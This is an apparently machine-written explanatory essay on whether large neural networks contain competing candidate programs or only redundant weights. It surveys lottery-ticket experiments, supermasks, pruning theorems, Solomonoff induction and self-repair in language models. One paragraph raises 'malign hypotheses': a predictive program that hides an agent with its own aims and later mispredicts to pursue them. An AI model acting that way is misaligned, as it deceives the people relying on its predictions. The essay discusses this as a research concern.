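# Do overparameterized neural networks hold competing hypotheses or redundant parameters?

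## Subnetworks, mixtures of programs and the question in dispute

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes those weights until the outputs are right. Engineers usually give a network far more weights than its task needs. After training, they can often delete most of the weights and the network still performs the task. But a network that starts at the smaller size with random weights usually performs worse after training than the one that was cut down. It is odd that training needs weights that the finished network can work without.

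One explanation is that a large network starts out containing a great many small programs, and training selects the ones that fit the data. On this view, the network resembles Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method from the 1960s that averages the forecasts of all computer programs. Other explanations give the spare weights a more ordinary role.

The oddity persists in large language models, though with limits. *Small LLMs* (2026) compared models pruned from larger ones with models of the same size that started from random weights and trained on the same stream of text. When pruning removed individual weights, the pruned model performed better, even if the model trained from scratch got a training budget as large as that of the whole pruning procedure. When pruning removed entire units, training from scratch could close the gap. So part of the advantage seems to come from which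 individual connections survive, in addition to the computing already spent on them.

"Most" also overstates what some current models can lose. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), the language model Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion weights, fell from 72.1% to 71.1% average accuracy after losing a fifth of its structure, and to 66.5% after losing half. The 4-billion-weight model of the same family fell further, from 65.4% to 63.0% and then to 47.6%, which suggests that larger networks have a greater share of spare structure.

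### Weights, loss and masks

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*). Without the non-linear functions, a stack of layers could be replaced by a single linear formula.

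The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Training usually proceeds by stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The procedure takes a small batch of examples, computes the loss on them, works out for each weight which direction of change would lower that loss, and moves every weight a little in that direction. With θ for the whole list of weights and L for the loss, one step is

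θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) collects the slopes of the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this many thousands of times from a random starting list, θ₀.

An overparameterized network has more weights than it needs to fit its training data. Pruning permanently sets some of them to zero, most simply those already closest to zero. A mask m is a list with a one for each weight kept and a zero for each weight deleted. The subnetwork is the network with weights m ⊙ θ, where each weight in θ is multiplied by its entry in m. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ masks. For a network of 266,000 weights, which is tiny by present standards, that number has about 80,000 digits. There are too many masks to search one by one, which is why the lottery metaphor has some appeal.

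### The experiment of 2018

Before 2018 the usual view was that pruned networks are simply hard to train from the start. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested whether that depends on where the start is. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Fill a network with random weights θ₀ and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a percentage of the trained weights, the smallest in magnitude; the survivors define the mask m.
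4. Rewind each surviving weight to the value it had in θ₀.

They then trained the rewound subnetwork, m ⊙ θ₀, and compared it with the full network. As a control, they kept the mask but drew new random values for the surviving weights. They usually repeated the cycle, removing about a fifth of the remaining weights each time, which left around 21% of the weights after seven rounds and under 4% after fifteen.

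Frankle and Carbin first tested Lenet, a network of 266,000 weights that learns to read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They measured speed by how early in training the loss on held-out images reached its minimum. With 21% of the weights left, the rewound subnetwork reached that point 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, its test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's. Its speed and accuracy did not fall back to the full network's level until only 3.6% of the weights were left.

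With 21% of the weights remaining, the rewound subnetwork reached its lowest loss 2.51 times as fast as the control, which used the same mask with fresh random values, and its accuracy was half a percentage point higher. The rewound subnetworks didn't begin to lose accuracy relative to the full network until only 2.9% of the weights remained, whereas the controls began to at around 21%. Frankle and Carbin named the successful subnetworks winning tickets because they had "won the initialization lottery".

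Every Lenet network with at least 5% of its weights in place reached 100% accuracy on the training set, including the fresh-start subnetworks. The fresh-start subnetworks learned more slowly and did worse on new images. For this network, then, it isn't enough to say that small networks get stuck in training and large ones don't.

The effects were larger on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Tickets from three convolutional networks (a design for images that slides the same small filters across the picture) reached their lowest loss up to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate. The control gave a less clear result, because moderate pruning followed by a fresh random start kept accuracy steady or raised it for two of the three networks. The mask therefore had some value even without the original starting weights.

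The mask carries information from the complete training run that produced it. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied a toy network that learns logical formulas. They found that applying the mask to the untrained weights brought accuracy to 86%, against 98% for the trained full network. A mask is also partly specific to the starting point it came from. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested masks that keep a tenth of an image network's weights. Such a mask led to 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when used with its own starting point, but 88.7% when moved to a network with a different random start. Reordering the mask so that its neurons matched their counterparts in the new network raised accuracy to 89.4%, recovering a bit over a quarter of the loss.

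Frankle and Carbin found that the weights of a winning ticket move further during training than the other weights do. A winning ticket therefore doesn't succeed because its weights start near their final values, and it is not a finished solution before training.

On VGG-19 and Resnet-18, which are deeper and closer to the networks used in practice, the procedure found no winning tickets at the standard learning rate. It worked at lower rates, or with warmup, where the learning rate rises gradually from zero. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) then ran the comparison at severe levels of pruning on networks up to the scale of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The percentages below are test accuracies under standard training settings.

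| Network and images | Full network | Ticket mask, original start | Ticket mask, fresh start | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

Only LeNet has a ticket that matches the full network. In the other rows, the original starting weights bring almost no advantage over fresh ones. Frankle and colleagues recovered the effect by changing step 4 so that the surviving weights were rewound to their values from early in the full network's training. Subnetworks matched the full network when the rewind point was at least about 0.8% of the way through training for ResNet-20, 1.6% for VGG-16 and about 5.5% for ResNet-50. The team stopped calling these subnetworks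 winning tickets because their initial weights were no longer random.

Whether a subnetwork can match the full network also depends on how many weights are pruned. When ResNet-20 kept more than 80% of its weights, even a random mask did as well as the full network. Between 80% and 13.4%, only masks from the pruning procedure did, and below 13.4%, no mask did. The claim that "subnetworks can do the whole job" is therefore both true and nontrivial only in the middle range.

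### The hypothesis and the conjecture

Frankle and Carbin drew two claims from their work, and much later confusion comes from treating them as one. The first, the lottery ticket hypothesis, is that a dense network with random initial weights θ₀ contains a subnetwork that, "when trained in isolation", "can match the test accuracy of the original network" in at most the same number of training steps. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest held-out loss at step j with test accuracy a. Under the hypothesis, there is a mask m for which the subnetwork m ⊙ θ₀ keeps only a small fraction of the weights and reaches its own lowest loss at step j′ ≤ j with accuracy a′ ≥ a.

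The lottery ticket conjecture is that training succeeds because "SGD seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights". On this account, large networks are easier to train because "there are more possible subnetworks from which training might recover a winning ticket". Frankle and Carbin called this an "untested conjecture" and repeated later in the same paper that they had not shown it empirically.

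The experiment could not have tested the conjecture, because steps 1 to 4 show what a subnetwork does after the rest of the network is removed, and the conjecture is about what happens while the rest is still there. A subnetwork could train well alone without being the reason the full network trained.

In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) collected more than thirty passages from papers, lectures and websites that use the lottery picture to explain why large networks succeed, some of which present the conjecture as an established result. They partly blame the name, and suggest that "trainable subnetworks hypothesis" would have been neutral. Even Flint, who carefully separates the two claims in the 2021 LessWrong essay *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, then uses the word "hypothesis" for the conjecture because everyone else seemed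 to.

The lottery ticket hypothesis has held up in an amended form. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that the evidence strongly indicates that tickets exist broadly, although attempts to find them without first training the full network have made limited progress. Frankle's doctoral thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023), places these subnetworks at initialization in small settings, but within the first 5% of training in large ones. The result for large settings complicates the claim that the candidates are all present before training begins.

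### A mixture of programs

The comparison with Solomonoff induction needs a definition of its own. Imagine a predictor that sees a sequence of symbols one at a time and must give a probability for each possible next symbol. Many programs could make such forecasts. A Bayesian mixture uses all of them at once, giving each program a weight that expresses how much trust it has earned. (These mixture weights have nothing to do with the weights inside a network. The shared word is unfortunate.)

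In Solomonoff's version the programs are all the programs that a general-purpose computer can run. The starting weight, or prior, of a program that is ℓ bits long is 2^(−ℓ), the form that *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses, so each additional bit of length halves it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the two rules by which any such mixture works. To predict, take the weighted average of the programs' forecasts:

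P(next symbol) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(next symbol).

After the symbol arrives, multiply each program's weight by the probability that the program had given to it, its likelihood, and rescale so that the weights again add up to one:

wᵢ ← wᵢ pᵢ(observed symbol) / Z.

Take just two programs. Program A is two bits shorter than program B, so A starts with four times the weight: odds of 4 to 1, or 80% against 20%. Suppose A gives probability 0.8 to each symbol that actually turns up, and B gives it 0.9. Every symbol then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.9 = 8/9. After 20 symbols they stand at

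4 × (8/9)²⁰ ≈ 0.38 to 1,

and B holds about 72.5% of the weight. B overtook A at the twelfth symbol. After a hundred symbols B would lead by about 33,000 to 1. The mixture's own forecasts improve along the way: it gave the first symbol a probability of 0.82, and would give the twenty-first about 0.87.

Throughout, A and B themselves stay exactly as they were. All the learning takes place in the weights between them.

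The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence is a sum over programs, so it is at least as large as any single term. For a program of length ℓ, that term is 2^(−ℓ) times the probability the program gives the sequence. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that program's by at most ℓ bits, however long the sequence is. If a thousand-bit program predicts the world well, not having identified it in advance adds at most a thousand bits to the mixture's loss.

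No machine can compute Solomonoff's mixture exactly. Sterkenburg retells an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor of zeros and ones, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. A program can generate this sequence, so a predictor that could learn every computable pattern would have to learn it, but by construction this predictor never does. Solomonoff's mixture does learn every computable pattern, so it cannot be computable. A neural network runs on real hardware, so it could at best approximate the mixture. Sterkenburg also doubts that favoring short programs matters as much as people claim, since the proof of reliability requires only that every program have some positive weight.

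A comment under Flint's essay explicitly links Solomonoff induction to lottery tickets. It treats Solomonoff induction as one case of a general pattern in which all the candidates exist at the start and learning selects among them. The tickets are programs, and the data raise the weights of some and lower the weights of the rest. The resemblance is suggestive, but a network has no obvious counterpart to the two rules. Flint points out that each neuron's output combines contributions from an enormous number of subnetworks. The network never computes one subnetwork's forecast, compares it with the data and adjusts a weight attached to that subnetwork. If the network does implement something like a mixture, it has to arise from gradient descent on weights that the candidates share.

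### Four readings of the same findings

On the separate-candidates reading, an overparameterized network contains many candidate programs from the start, each able to do the task alone, and training shifts influence towards those that predict well. On the redundancy reading, the surplus weights are many ways of writing down one function, so pruning removes repetition rather than losing candidates. On the kernel reading, a wide network barely changes its internal features during training and behaves almost like a linear model that only adjusts how much each of its initial random features counts. On the landscape reading, surplus weights let training keep lowering the loss where a smaller network would get stuck, and they are no longer needed once training has found a solution.

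Whether the extra parameters hold competing hypotheses or are redundant matters because a program can predict well by containing an agent with its own aims, which could later mispredict to further them. Such a program is a malign hypothesis. If the network contains complete programs from the start, one of them may be malign and gain influence just by predicting accurately. If the surplus weights are only repetition or only make the loss easier to reduce, training would first have to build a malign program.

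## The case for separate candidate programs

Kokotajlo described the simplest version of the separate-candidates reading in *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?* (2020), a question on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. In this version, a large network with random weights contains a subnetwork that is "already decent at the task", and training reinforces that subnetwork and dampens all the others so that they don't interfere. LessWrong's *lottery ticket hypothesis* page defines the term in much the same way, with training "increasing weight on the lottery ticket sub-network" and reducing it elsewhere. After an exchange with the researcher Daniel Filan, Kokotajlo marked his synopsis as "importantly wrong", or at least ahead of the evidence, but there are more careful versions.

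In *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Flint treats the network as an ensemble of a huge number of subnetworks. Some happen to have starting weights that let them learn quickly and generalize well, for reasons nobody yet understands. As in Frankle and Carbin's conjecture, training finds these subnetworks and improves them. Flint adds that they gain influence while the others lose it. In this version, a winning subnetwork's only advantage is its starting weights, and it still has a lot to learn.

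The comment under Flint's essay that links tickets to Solomonoff induction goes further and drops the subnetworks. The commenter is evidently John Wentworth, since the comment explains and defends Wentworth's own proposal, in which the tickets are functions in the network's tangent space. Wentworth cares most about whether training is "a selection process rather than a construction process". A selection process mostly reweights complete models that the random initialization has fixed, while a construction process assembles one model bit by bit. Solomonoff induction selects from all possible programs, and Wentworth contrasts it with biological evolution, which needed a long time to build anything that pursues goals.

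Selection would explain how a network learns a mechanism whose parts are useless on their own. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Arike, 2023) reports a suggestion by Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of trained networks. Language models develop an induction circuit, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. One part of the circuit records which word came before each word, and another uses that record to look up what followed the current word last time. Each part lowers the loss only if the other is present, so it is hard to see how small improvements could get started. If the random initial weights happen to include a crude version of one part, training can begin to develop the other. Each part then becomes more useful as the other improves, and the ability appears suddenly. Nanda stressed that other explanations are possible, and this one requires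 only a lucky component at the start, which is much less than a complete program.

This reading may also explain why larger networks do better. Ten extra weights multiply the number of masks by 1,024, so a larger network has vastly more tickets. Abram Demski, answering Kokotajlo's question, noted that the benefit depends on how ticket quality is distributed. If outstanding tickets are extremely rare, adding tickets improves the best one only slowly, but if the distribution has a long tail, the improvement continues as networks grow. Arike adds that harder tasks probably need larger tickets, which would offset some of the gain.

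A commenter under Arike's essay may give the best argument for thinking of training as a search over many programs. A large network can hold many candidate circuits that share parts, and gradient descent can explore them all at once while computing each shared part only once. The commenter argues that this is exponentially faster than evaluating each candidate separately, as an ordinary search does, and that pruning afterwards just extracts one of the better candidates. If that were right, it would explain why training needs the extra weights and why the finished network can do without them.

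### What the reading requires

The comparison with Solomonoff's mixture holds only if four things are true of the network:

- The candidates exist before training, and each is complete from input to output.
- Each candidate has its own output, and some quantity in the network acts as its weight.
- Training changes that quantity according to how well the candidate itself predicts.
- Candidates that fall behind stay intact, with less weight, and can recover.

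Losing programs must persist so that they can recover if the data changes. In the earlier example, program B had overtaken program A after 20 symbols, leaving the odds for A at 0.38 to 1. If every new symbol then favors A by 9 to 8, A regains the lead after nine more symbols. It recovers this quickly because the mixture left A unchanged while A was losing. If "dampening" a subnetwork means overwriting its weights, the network has no unchanged subnetwork to return to.

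Flint's version relaxes the first requirement, since the winning subnetworks have to be trained. The strongest evidence for separate candidate programs comes from work in which the subnetworks don't need training.

### Subnetworks that work without training

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, varied the parts of Frankle and Carbin's procedure one at a time. The exact starting values of the surviving weights mattered little. Flint recounts that the team could replace every positive starting value with 1 and every negative one with −1, and the subnetwork still trained well. But the advantage disappeared when the team froze the deleted weights at their starting values instead of setting them to zero. This is probably because training had already been pushing those weights towards zero, so setting them to zero completes part of the training.

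This led Zhou and colleagues to try masks on untrained networks. They kept the weights that a training run had made large without changing their sign, reset those weights to their random starting values, and tested the network without further training. According to Arike, accuracy was as high as 86% on MNIST digits and 41% on CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing would give 10% on either. The team called such a mask a supermask. They then trained only the mask, leaving the random weights unchanged, which raised accuracy to 95.3% and 65.4%. Flint puts a simple linear classifier at 88% on MNIST, slightly above the first kind of supermask and well below the second. An accuracy of 65.4% is still poor for CIFAR-10.

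Ramanujan and colleagues (2019) closed the gap with a better way of searching for the mask. Arike describes their untrained subnetworks as exactly matching networks trained in the usual way. But *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) points out that the networks differed in size. A random Wide ResNet50, once pruned, was as accurate as a fully trained ResNet34, which is a smaller network. The random network therefore had to be larger, but apparently only by a constant factor.

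Flint also mentions a Google Brain project that searched for patterns of connections that work with almost any weights. The resulting networks could solve control problems whether every weight was set to 1, 2 or 10. Evidently a pattern of connections can encode a program that depends very little on the values of the weights.

These results support the first half of Kokotajlo's synopsis, that some subnetworks are decent before training. They don't show whether training reinforces those same subnetworks, which is the second half. In the exchange under the post, Kokotajlo argued that the ticket at the start and the ticket at the end are most likely the same one, since Frankle and Carbin find the first by rewinding the second. Otherwise, he argued, training would have to destroy a ticket and build a new one in exactly the same place. Filan replied that this is probably what happens, because the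 weights in a ticket change in response to all the other weights around them. Filan then noticed that they had been discussing two kinds of ticket. A rewound ticket performs badly until it is trained, whereas a supermask, which is found by direct search rather than by rewinding a trained network, performs well untrained. Nobody in the exchange knew of a subnetwork that came from rewinding and also performed well untrained, and Kokotajlo then withdrew the synopsis.

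### Why a random network contains almost anything

According to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, a sufficiently large random network contains an untrained subnetwork as accurate as a trained network. Mathematicians have proved versions of the hypothesis, and their proofs show what "contains" means here.

If one connection should have weight 0.50, pruning can only approximate it by keeping or deleting random weights between −1 and 1, such as −0.83, −0.47, 0.21, 0.36, 0.58 and 0.74. The nearest single weight is 0.58, which is off by 0.08. But the weights of parallel connections add up, so pruning can also keep several, and 0.74 + 0.58 − 0.83 = 0.49 is off by only 0.01. Six weights have 64 subsets, and each additional weight doubles that number.

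To get within an error ε of the target with a single number takes about 1/ε random draws, or roughly a hundred for an error of 0.01. With sums of subsets, the required number of draws n grows only as log(1/ε):

n ≥ C log(1/ε) draws are enough for some subset S to satisfy |w − Σ_{i∈S} Xᵢ| ≤ ε,

where w is the target weight, the Xᵢ are the random numbers and C is a constant. A tenfold gain in precision therefore costs a fixed number of extra draws. George Lueker proved this in 1998, and with high probability the same draws work for every target in the range at once.

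The rest of the proof extends this to whole networks. Pensia and colleagues replace each connection of the target network with a small bundle of two-step connections through extra units. These units replace negative values with zero, so half of the bundle handles positive inputs and the other half negative ones. Pruning some of the second-step connections in each bundle leaves a subset whose sum approximates the target weight. Each layer of the target takes two layers of the random network, so the random network has to be twice as deep.

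Its width depends on the proof. For a target with l layers of width d, Malach and colleagues (2020) needed a random network of width about d⁵l²/ε². Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020) brought the width down to about d² log(dl), for weights drawn from a special distribution. Pensia and colleagues reduced it to

width of order d log(dl / min(ε, δ)),

where δ is the permitted chance that the random draw fails. Take a target with five layers of 100 units, and set ε and δ to 0.01. Leaving out constants, the first bound asks for a width of 2.5 million billion and the last for about 1,100. Pensia and colleagues also proved that this is close to the best possible. Some two-layer networks of width d are out of reach unless the random network has width of at least the order of d log(1/ε).

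Later theorems extend the result to many other designs. *Polynomially Overparameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (da Cunha, d'Amore and Natale, 2023) lists proofs for convolutional networks, residual networks (in which some signals skip layers) and networks with only two possible weight values. The latest result it lists, by Kumar and Natale in 2025, covers quantized weights, which can take only a limited set of values. It lists no theorem for transformers, the design behind current language models. But the subset-sum argument works one weight at a time, so it doesn't seem specific to image networks.

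Candidates do exist before training, if existing means that some mask would produce them. But Pensia and colleagues show that, with high probability, a single random network can be pruned to approximate *every* target network of the given size. If it contains a subnetwork that reads digits correctly, it also contains one that reads every 3 as an 8. A function's presence at the start therefore doesn't help predict which function training will find.

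Ten parallel connections with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/1,024 can produce any weight between 0 and 1, to within a thousandth, if some of them are deleted. The mask that selects which connections to keep is the target weight written in binary. It would be odd to say that the connections already contained the number 0.3, except in the sense that they contained every other number in that range too. A random network works the same way, though its weights aren't neat powers of 1/2, and its mask is another way of writing the target network's weights.

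### Tickets that work on other images

If a ticket's advantage comes from something present at the start, that advantage might carry over to data that wasn't used to find the ticket. In *One ticket to win them all*, Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019) tested this on six image datasets, including photographs of objects, house numbers, clothing and places. They found a ticket by training and pruning on one dataset, then trained that ticket on another and compared it with a random subnetwork of the same size.

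The tickets transferred well. Those from the two largest collections, ImageNet and Places365, performed nearly as well as tickets found on the target collection itself. The variety of the source images mattered as well as their number. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, but tickets from CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, consistently transferred better. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, the large VGG19 network learned the training images too closely and did badly on new ones. When the team had removed only a few weights, tickets from other collections did far better on Fashion-MNIST than tickets found on Fashion-MNIST itself. VGG19 tickets also mostly transferred between training algorithms.

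This is good evidence that tickets have a property that is useful beyond one dataset. It is weaker evidence for ready-made programs, and in some ways it counts against them. A program for recognizing sneakers would not recognize kitchens, so if the same ticket is a good start for both, it probably carries something generally useful for learning from images. Morcos and colleagues also gave the ticket a new random output layer whenever they moved it, because the datasets have different classes, so the part that transferred was never a complete rule from inputs to outputs.

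The team rewound the tickets' weights to their values after one pass through the data for the smaller datasets and after three passes for the two largest, so the weights already reflected some learning from the source images. A full training run took 160 passes for VGG19 and 90 for ResNet50, the other network in the study.

Much of what the mask contributes also comes from how many connections it keeps in each layer, rather than which ones. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues used fresh random weights and shuffled the mask. Shuffling it within each layer, which preserved the number of weights per layer, did some harm, but shuffling it across the whole network did much more. Pruning every layer of VGG19 by 99% would leave too few weights in the first layer, only 18 of 1,792.

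### What was running before the mask

Suppose a unit in the full network receives two signals, a and b, and computes a − b, replacing negative results with zero. If the mask deletes the connection from b, the unit passes on a. When a is 1 and b is 2, the unit outputs 0 without the mask and 1 with it. The rest of the subnetwork depends on that 1, but in the full network it receives 0.

The same thing happens at nearly every unit when a mask removes most of the connections. Arike quotes Wentworth's example of a subnetwork that recognizes dogs. Before pruning, its neurons don't respond to dogs because they are still connected to everything outside the subnetwork, so nothing leads gradient descent to strengthen them as dog detectors. The mask creates the detector by cutting those connections. Zhou and colleagues themselves suggested thinking of masking as a form of training.

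In a network with a single hidden layer, deleting whole neurons doesn't change what the remaining neurons compute, so any subnetwork found this way was already running before the pruning. But da Cunha and colleagues report that Malach and colleagues proved this kind of pruning is equivalent to keeping random features and training only the last layer, and that such a model can't efficiently approximate even a single ordinary neuron. The existence theorems depend on being able to cut individual connections, which can change what the units compute.

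Da Cunha and colleagues prove a theorem for deep convolutional networks in which pruning removes entire filters and regular blocks of weights. For a layer of 3 × 3 filters with 64 outputs, their bound widens the random network by a factor of 9⁵ × 64⁵, about 63 trillion, multiplied by a constant and a squared logarithm. They expect better mathematics to lower this bound, so it shouldn't count as proof that such subnetworks are absent from networks of realistic size, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them there.

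### How much of the learning is in the mask

The amount of information in a mask can be counted. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and a mask keeps 100 of them. The number of such masks is

(1000 choose 100) ≈ 6 × 10¹³⁹ ≈ 2⁴⁶⁴,

so picking out one of them takes about 464 bits. Each label in a ten-class problem supplies at most 3.3 bits, so the data would have to include at least 140 labeled examples to single out that mask. If many masks work equally well, less information is enough, but the discount is small. A million equally good masks save only 20 of the 464 bits.

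LeNet has 266,000 weights, and a mask that keeps half of them can hold about 266,000 bits. The labels of all 60,000 MNIST training images take up about 199,000 bits. In principle, a mask therefore has room to record the correct answer to every training example, even if the weights contain no information about digits. If a supermask lets such a network classify digits, most of what the network has learned must be in the mask.

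Finding the best subnetwork is also hard. Pensia and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes it as an open problem to quickly find tickets with state-of-the-art accuracy near the start of training. Earlier shortcuts scored weights one by one before training. They seem to have found only a good number of weights to keep in each layer and lost whatever was specific to the starting weights. The paper's own method works around these weaknesses by doing more learning. It lets each mask value vary smoothly between zero and one, and optimizes the whole mask together.

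The information count does not refute selection, because Solomonoff induction would fail the same test. A 464-bit program starts with a weight of 2⁻⁴⁶⁴, and the mixture needs about 464 bits of evidence before that program dominates, even though the mixture learns only by choosing among programs. Picking the right candidate out of 10¹³⁹ takes as much information as constructing it. Solomonoff's mixture counts as selection because it runs every program and scores each one separately.

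A network can't strengthen one candidate subnetwork without altering others, because it has far too few weights. The example has 10¹³⁹ candidates but only 1,000 weights. Each weight belongs to a tenth of the candidates, so changing it alters about 10¹³⁸ of them at once.

### Could gradients still do the selecting?

Defenders of this reading can reasonably answer that selection doesn't require a separate score for each subnetwork if the gradient adds up the right effects. Every weight belongs to many subnetworks, some helpful and some harmful, and at the start of training its gradient sums its effects through all of them. A weight that mostly serves helpful subnetworks is pushed in their favor, so training selects among the candidates in aggregate without listing them.

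There is something to this. In a network of simple units without added constants, the output for a given input is a sum over all the active paths from input to output, and the gradient for a weight is a sum over the paths that run through it. The question is what decides whether a path gets credit. A simplified model shows the answer. Let the network's output be a weighted sum of fixed candidates, f = Σ cᵢgᵢ, and train the coefficients cᵢ to reduce the squared error against the right answers y. Each coefficient then changes at a rate proportional to

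the average of (y − f) × gᵢ over the training examples.

If the output f starts near zero, this is the average of y × gᵢ, which measures how well the candidate alone matches the right answers. The defenders are therefore right about the first few steps, when each candidate gains influence based on its individual fit. After that, y − f is the error of the whole network, so a candidate gains influence by correcting what the others still get wrong.

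Gradient descent can weight candidates very differently from a Bayesian mixture. Suppose candidate A always gives the right answer plus some interference, and candidate C gives only the interference, which has no correlation with the right answers. C is useless as a predictor, so a Bayesian mixture would drive its weight towards zero. Gradient descent first raises A's coefficient, which adds the interference to the network's error, and then moves C's coefficient below zero to cancel it. Training ends with coefficients of 1 for A and −1 for C, so C has as much influence as A, and the network is exactly right. Because C gained its influence by cancelling A's interference, the result is better described as one program that training built from two parts.

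Training a real network also changes the candidates themselves, which the simplified model leaves out. This makes it even harder to match a subnetwork at the end of training with one from the start. Whether parts of a network still keep some independence during training is an empirical question.

Literal selection among candidates does seem to work after pretraining, the long first stage of training on general data. *Neural Thickets* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the weight settings near those of a large pretrained model are specialists that do well on particular tasks. One can draw settings at random, keep the best few and combine them, without gradient descent. In small or undertrained models, such specialists take up a negligible share of the space of weight settings, and finding one takes a structured method such as gradient descent. Training apparently has to make specialists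 common before random selection can find them.

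## The case for redundancy

The redundancy reading starts from the fact that very many settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ masks, so it can seem to contain many candidate hypotheses, but much of this apparent variety is one function expressed by different weights.

Take a hidden unit with input weights w and output weight a. For an input x it adds a·φ(w·x) to the next layer, where φ is the unit's non-linear function. Now add a second unit with the same input weights and divide the output weight between the two:

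ga·φ(w·x) + (1 − g)a·φ(w·x) = a·φ(w·x).

This holds for every value of g. At g = 0.5 the two units contribute equally, at g = 1 the second contributes nothing, and at g = 3 the first overshoots and the second subtracts the excess. These settings form a straight line through the space of weights, and the function is the same all along it. (The landscape reading uses such lines too, because splitting a neuron can give training a way out of a place where it was stuck.)

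Suppose two hidden units have the same input weights, and the first carries a fraction g of their combined output weight. At g = 1, pruning the second unit changes nothing. At g = 0.5, pruning it halves the signal, and a little retraining can restore the signal by doubling the first unit's output weight. Neither case removes a competing hypothesis, because both units compute the same function of the input.

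### Orderings, rescalings and idle units

Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, also leaves the function unchanged, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. A layer of h units has h! orderings. Lenet, the digit-recognition network in Frankle and Carbin's experiment, has hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, so each function it can compute has about 300! × 100! ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁷² versions that differ only in the order of the hidden units.

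When φ replaces negative numbers with zero, a unit's weights can also be rescaled without changing the network's output. Doubling the unit's input weights and its constant doubles the unit's output, and halving its output weight cancels the change. The same works for any positive factor, so each of Lenet's 400 hidden units adds a direction in which the weights can move without affecting what the network computes.

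Idle units leave more parameters free than duplicate units do. Suppose a unit reads an image of 784 pixels and has one output weight. If that output weight is zero, the 784 input weights and the constant can take any values. If the unit is a duplicate, all 785 of those numbers must match another unit's, and only the split g is free. A random setting of the weights is therefore much more likely to contain nearly idle units than near-duplicates, so "spare copies" is a slightly misleading name for what pruning mostly removes. Inputs can also be idle, and Scherlis and Belrose (2025) mention an example in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*: some pixels play no part in a set of handwritten digits, so the weights attached to them make no difference on that data.

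Units can be reordered and weights rescaled for practically every function, so neither change favors one function over another. But the number of idle units depends on how many the function needs. For example, a function that needs 30 of LeNet's 300 first-layer units leaves 270 idle.

Redundancy would explain why engineers can delete most of a trained network's weights. It would also explain why Qwen3-32B lost less accuracy from pruning than the 4-billion-weight version, if both learned similar things and the larger model had more spare capacity. But even the larger model lost accuracy when half of its structure was removed, so some of that half was in use. Redundancy also describes the finished network, so it doesn't explain why a network that starts at the smaller size learns less well. One of the other readings is needed to explain that.

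If two subnetworks can each perform the task because they are copies of one function, as the redundancy reading holds, they should agree on every input, including inputs unlike the training data. Rival programs, as in the separate-candidates reading, would agree on the training data but differ on some other inputs.

### When other parts compensate

Trained language models can partly compensate when a researcher removes one of their components, which can look like a backup program taking over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, using a model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They then removed the model's attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, one at a time by replacing each layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts.

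"The Hydra Effect" compared each layer's direct contribution to the score of a language model's preferred next word with how far that score fell when the layer was removed. The fall should be at least as large as the contribution, because later layers also lose something they were using, but it was usually smaller. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more. Such changes made up for about 70% of the lost score at the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for such backups.

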